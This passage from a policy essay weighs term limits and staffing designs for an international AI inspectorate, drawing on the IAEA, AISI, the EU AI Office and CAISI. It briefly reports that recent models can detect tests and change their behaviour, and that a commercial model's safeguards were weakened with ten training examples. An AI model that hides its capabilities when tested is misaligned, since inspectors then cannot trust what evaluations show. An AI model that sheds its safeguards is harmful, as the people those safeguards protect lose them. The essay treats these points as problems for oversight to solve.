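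The 4 per cent figure is a weaker argument against a seven-year limit than it appears, because it would also count against a three-year term. After three years, only 25 per cent of the technical knowledge would still be useful. To keep every inspector above 50 per cent by replacing people, an agency would have to send them away after 18 months, when many would still be learning to inspect.

### Keeping up without leaving

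Outdated knowledge justifies making people leave only if they cannot update it on the job. A surgeon who trained 20 years ago has usually learned newer operations since, and her hospital does not dismiss her when the old ones become obsolete.

Suppose an inspector's technical knowledge has a half-life of 1.5 years, and once a year she studies enough to close half the gap between what she knows and what a fully up-to-date specialist knows. Her knowledge soon settles into a yearly cycle, falling from 73 per cent of the specialist's just after she studies to 46 per cent just before she studies again. It averages about 58 per cent, however long she stays.

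| Length of service | Average technical knowledge, no renewal | With a yearly catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 54% | 69% |
| 7 years | 30% | 63% |
| 25 years | 9% | 60% |

*Illustration only, averaged over the whole period of service, with a half-life of 1.5 years.*

If staff never update their knowledge, those on three-year terms are six times as up to date as those who stay for 25 years. Even this incomplete catch-up cuts their lead to nine percentage points. An agency could therefore gain more by giving staff time to study than by shortening their contracts.

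Inspectors would need time for research and access to current models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, offers some of both. Its *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for a research post that closed in September 2026, lists pre-release access to several frontier models and five days a year for learning. Five days is only about 2 per cent of a working year, but the job itself is research on attacking and protecting models, which must keep staff far more current than the five days do.

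The career of Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist until 2026, suggests that a specialist can adapt without changing jobs. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he first spent about 80 per cent of his technical advising on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Two years later he spent 20 per cent of it on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and the rest across most of the institute's research teams. The field had changed in the meantime. When the institute began research on defences for controlling untrustworthy models, no developer had any in place, so its staff had to simulate them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed some. But Irving is one exceptional researcher, and his job left him unusually free to follow the field.

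Some knowledge is hard to get outside the companies. Irving says that work requiring very large training runs or full access to the internals of the newest models is easiest inside a developer. He once thought that most useful safety research was of this kind, but after two years in government he concluded that he had been wrong. Sabbaticals at developers could give inspectors this knowledge, but they would be riskier than the ones proposed for nuclear inspectors, who could go to a country that they do not inspect. An AI inspector would have only a handful of frontier developers to choose from, and the agency would inspect all of them. She would at least have to stay out of inspections of her host for some years afterwards. Universities and independent research groups would be safer hosts, though they would teach her less about how developers train their newest models.

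### How public bodies employ AI specialists

The closest existing equivalents to an AI inspectorate are a few national and regional bodies. They employ specialists in quite different ways, and none of the three largest Western ones appears to publish a turnover rate.

The British institute started with short appointments. In May 2024 a civil service notice advertised a technical post at the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, for 12 to 24 months. The recruit could be a temporary employee, a civil servant on loan from another department, or someone seconded from an outside employer. If the post had taken two years to learn, the recruit would have left just as she became competent, so the government presumably wanted knowledge that recruits already had. Longer-lasting jobs seem to have followed. In December 2025 a job board listed the institute's *Research Scientist,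 Open Source Technical Safeguards* as a permanent post, although a single listing is weak evidence of general policy. In November 2026 the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, still mentioned secondments and consulting contracts alongside ordinary employment.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. It has already lost some of its most senior scientists, and its careers page quotes both Irving and Yarin Gal, who was a research director, and labels them "former". Irving officially started in April 2024 and announced his departure about two years later. He cited family reasons and planned to move back to California, start a non-profit research organisation and continue advising the institute. Since no term limit forced him to leave, a generous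 one would not have kept him.

The European Union's AI Office, founded in 2024, enforces the EU's AI Act. European Commission (2026) distinguishes permanent officials from two kinds of non-permanent staff: temporary agents, who fill vacant posts for a set time or do highly specialised work, and contract agents, who add capacity in fields with too few officials. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) advertises about 40 contract jobs for 2027, if the budget allows. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. The AI Office would then be hiring many of its enforcers under a limit one year shorter than the IAEA's, and this group would not have the long-term contracts that soften the IAEA's limit.

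The job descriptions cover both kinds of knowledge. Technology specialists would build tests and evaluate models. Operations specialists would keep track of the office's dealings with each AI company and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines. The second role is close to being the office's institutional memory, and it has the same six-year maximum. If the office fills all 40 posts in 2027 and everyone stays the full six years, they will all have to leave in 2033.

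In 2025, according to Transformer, the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that in 2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. That is about 20 fewer than the plan implied. Slow hiring could explain the whole difference, or some people may have left. Politis's *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two enforcement units had 71 people between them by August. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued in late 2024 that these units needed at least 200.

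Transformer blames slow procedures, low pay compared with AI companies and a small pool of candidates. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, while the British institute can fill technical jobs from almost anywhere. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the British institute in 2025, and at least one specialist had earlier gone the other way. An international agency would have a much wider choice of candidates than the AI Office, but its members would probably expect it to spread posts among them, and few countries train many frontier AI specialists.

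Leadership turnover at the US body has had little to do with contracts. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by autumn 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head, and the director of its parent institute was standing in.

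The centre has also lost other people, though ABC News does not report how many. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the government was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. With so small a budget, losing three senior people would matter a good deal, even if the centre's contracts were sensible.

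In bodies like these, a seven-year limit might affect very few people. If a quarter of technical staff left each year for other reasons, such as better pay at AI companies, only about 13 per cent of recruits would stay seven years, compared with 48 per cent if a tenth left each year. An AI agency with high voluntary turnover would gain little by abolishing a term limit, because its main difficulty would be keeping people for three years.

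### Three ways to staff an agency

An AI agency could put everyone on three-year terms, copy the IAEA's seven-year limit, or combine a permanent core with specialists who rotate. The comparison below assumes that half of the posts are for testing models and half are for following particular developers over time. Testers arrive with most of the skills they need and become competent in six months, while staff who follow a developer take two years. In the mixed design, the core staff follow developers and stay for 25 years, and the testers leave after three. Each departure leaves a post vacant for six months, as in the turnover model used for the IAEA.

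| | Three-year terms | Seven-year limit | Permanent core with rotating testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-time with a competent tester | 71% | 87% | 71% |
| Post-time with a competent person following a developer | 29% | 67% | 90% |
| Both kinds of post together | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Average technical knowledge, no renewal | 54% | 30% | Testers 54%, core 9% |
| Average technical knowledge, yearly catch-up | 69% | 63% | Testers 69%, core 60% |
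| Staff who leave each year | 33% | 14% | 19% |
| Staff who were already there five years earlier | 0% | 29% | 40% |

*Illustration only. The last two rows ignore vacancies.*

Three-year terms work badly for tracking developers over time. Each person spends two years learning the job and one year doing it properly, and the post then sits empty for six months. Nobody on the staff would have worked on a case from five years earlier, so the agency would depend entirely on its files. Three-year terms keep testers fairly current, but with a yearly catch-up, staff under a seven-year limit would come within six percentage points of testers on three-year terms.

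The mixed design and the seven-year limit provide similar amounts of competent post-time overall. The mixed design has more experienced staff following developers, where experience counts most, but less experienced testers. Its core staff would also have to spend time keeping up with the field. If that took a fifth of their working hours, their competent time would fall from 90 to 72 per cent of full-time work. For staff under a seven-year limit who studied as much, it would fall from 67 to 53 per cent.

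The result depends on whether the two jobs can be separated. If the person who follows a developer also has to test its models, a core that does no technical work will lose the ability to ask good questions. The agency could guard against this by pairing each core inspector with a tester and giving both some hands-on work. The half-and-half split is also arbitrary. A new agency might do better to start with a small core and enlarge it as it learns which jobs take longest to master.

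The EU has a version of this arrangement for its advisers. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts began two-year terms in June 2026, so the AI Office can consult people who have jobs elsewhere. The IAEA's Department of Safeguards had a similar mix of long-serving and short-term professionals in 2011.

Whichever limit it chose, a new agency would have to avoid waves of departures like the OPCW's. It could do so by giving its first recruits terms of different lengths.

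A term limit could make testers less independent, though this effect is harder to tabulate. Belfield expects international oversight to concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies, which are also among the most likely future employers of anyone who can test a frontier model. Suppose a tester on a three-year term has ten months left and has found a weakness in a developer's newest model. She has to decide how serious it is when she may soon apply to that developer for a job. Many nuclear inspectors depend instead on their governments for their next post.

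Banning testers from working for developers for a year after they leave would weaken this conflict of interest. But if the value of technical knowledge halves every 1.5 years, a tester who did no technical work during the ban would lose over a third of it. The agency would probably also have to pay her for that year, which would add about a third to the salary cost of a three-year term, or a seventh to that of a seven-year term. Agencies could also keep former employees of a company from working on that company's cases. Such rules would already apply to plenty of people, because the British institute employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

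Core staff would not need another employer, so they could annoy a developer without worrying about their next job. But they might become too comfortable with a developer after dealing with the same people for ten years. Moving them to a different developer every four or five years would help, although there are so few companies that an inspector could eventually return to one she had been assigned to before.

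Permanent jobs alone would not protect staff from political control, because superiors could still stop an inspector from publishing a report. According to ABC News, some critics of the US centre's informal new reporting line to the White House worry that officials could alter or mute its findings. Other people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre stopped publishing its research in 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

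Governments without large AI industries would have their own reason to prefer short terms. Like developing countries at the IAEA, they could place more of their nationals in the inspectorate and get them back with new skills. But returning staff would need AI processors to work with. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud regions, only 30 of which offer such processors. A tester who returned to a country without them could still advise its government and test smaller models, but her knowledge of frontier models would probably fade within a few years.

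### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear inspector can weigh a cylinder, measure its enrichment and state the margin of error. An AI inspector can make some similar checks, such as how many chips a data centre holds, whether anyone has tampered with them and how much computing a training run used. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. This work is close to material accountancy, and inspectors who do it could probably work under terms similar to the IAEA's.

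However, the amount of computing does not show what a model can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour computing thresholds because regulators can count computing objectively, while tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. But they accept that better training methods will let developers build equally capable models with less computing. Any fixed threshold therefore goes out of date, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year.

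Judging capabilities directly is much less like measurement. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by almost 30 percentage points because of the setup around the model. An inspector who used only the standard setup would have underestimated what the model could do, and repeating the test more carefully would not have revealed the gap. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester failed to draw it out.

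Some models may also hide what they can do. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites evidence that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. A cylinder of uranium, by contrast, has the same enrichment whether or not anyone is measuring it. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and training records does not solve the problem of test detection. He also warns that oversight weakens as systems surpass the abilities of the people who judge them, but cautions that his six cases cannot separate this effect from the weakness of young institutions.

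Nuclear inspectors also make judgements that measurements cannot settle, such as whether a state has declared everything. But the IAEA has plenty of routine measurement for newcomers to do while they learn. An agency that mainly evaluated AI models would have less, so its newcomers would have to make difficult judgements sooner. This strengthens the case for keeping some staff long enough to supervise them.

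The things to be inspected also differ. A state needs a plant to enrich uranium, but anyone can copy a trained model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can download and alter it on their own machines. Gomes reports an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Inspecting data centres would not reveal such changes. Knowledge of sites and suppliers would help an inspector follow the largest developers, but it would be little help in finding thousands of people who modify models at home.

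The frontier AI industry, however, is more concentrated than the nuclear industry. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. An AI agency might need files on ten developers, whereas the IAEA has files on more than 180 states. The AI agency would need few specialists to maintain its files, so each specialist's departure would matter more.

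Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private companies, and develops quickly and unpredictably, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a precedent can be useful because it would not transfer. The seven-year limit is a good example. Seven years has no special significance for AI, and the fear of legal claims to permanent employment, which helped produce the limit at the IAEA, would not arise in the same way if a new agency wrote clear contracts from the start. But the IAEA's difficulty in keeping people who know a long-running case could easily recur, because part of what an AI inspectorate knew about a developer's history would also be in its inspectors'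 memories.

### AI tools and the cost of turnover

AI tools could reduce the harm from turnover by helping newcomers learn faster. A new inspector could ask a language model to list every time a developer had changed its account of an incident, and get in an afternoon what would once have taken weeks of reading. If such tools cut the time needed to learn to follow a developer from two years to one, short terms would benefit most. The share of time that a competent person holds a post would rise from 29 to 57 per cent under three-year terms, from 67 to 80 per cent under a seven-year limit, and from 90 to 94 per cent for a permanent core. Nobody has yet shown that tools have this effect in an inspectorate.

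Software can also preserve a departing tester's methods. The British institute's Misuse Red Team builds automated attacks that use language models to look for ways around a developer's safeguards. A successor can run these attacks on the next model without having written them. But developers fix the weaknesses the attacks find, so somebody has to keep inventing new ones. If nobody on the staff fully understands a tool, it could keep producing reassuring results long after it has stopped working.

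As at the IAEA, tools could not recover what nobody wrote down, such as an inspector's impression that a developer's safety team was afraid of its managers. The agency could interview inspectors about such impressions before they left, and use an AI model to search the interviews.

The agency would also have to choose which AI models to use, and the strongest come from the companies it would inspect. If it used a developer's model to examine that developer's records, the model might favour its maker, and the company running it might see confidential findings. A rival's model might be biased against the developer. The agency could instead download a model with published weights and run it on its own machines, which would keep the files under its control. Its staff would still have to check whether the model had missed something, and people who had already seen a developer leave something out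 would be best placed to do that.
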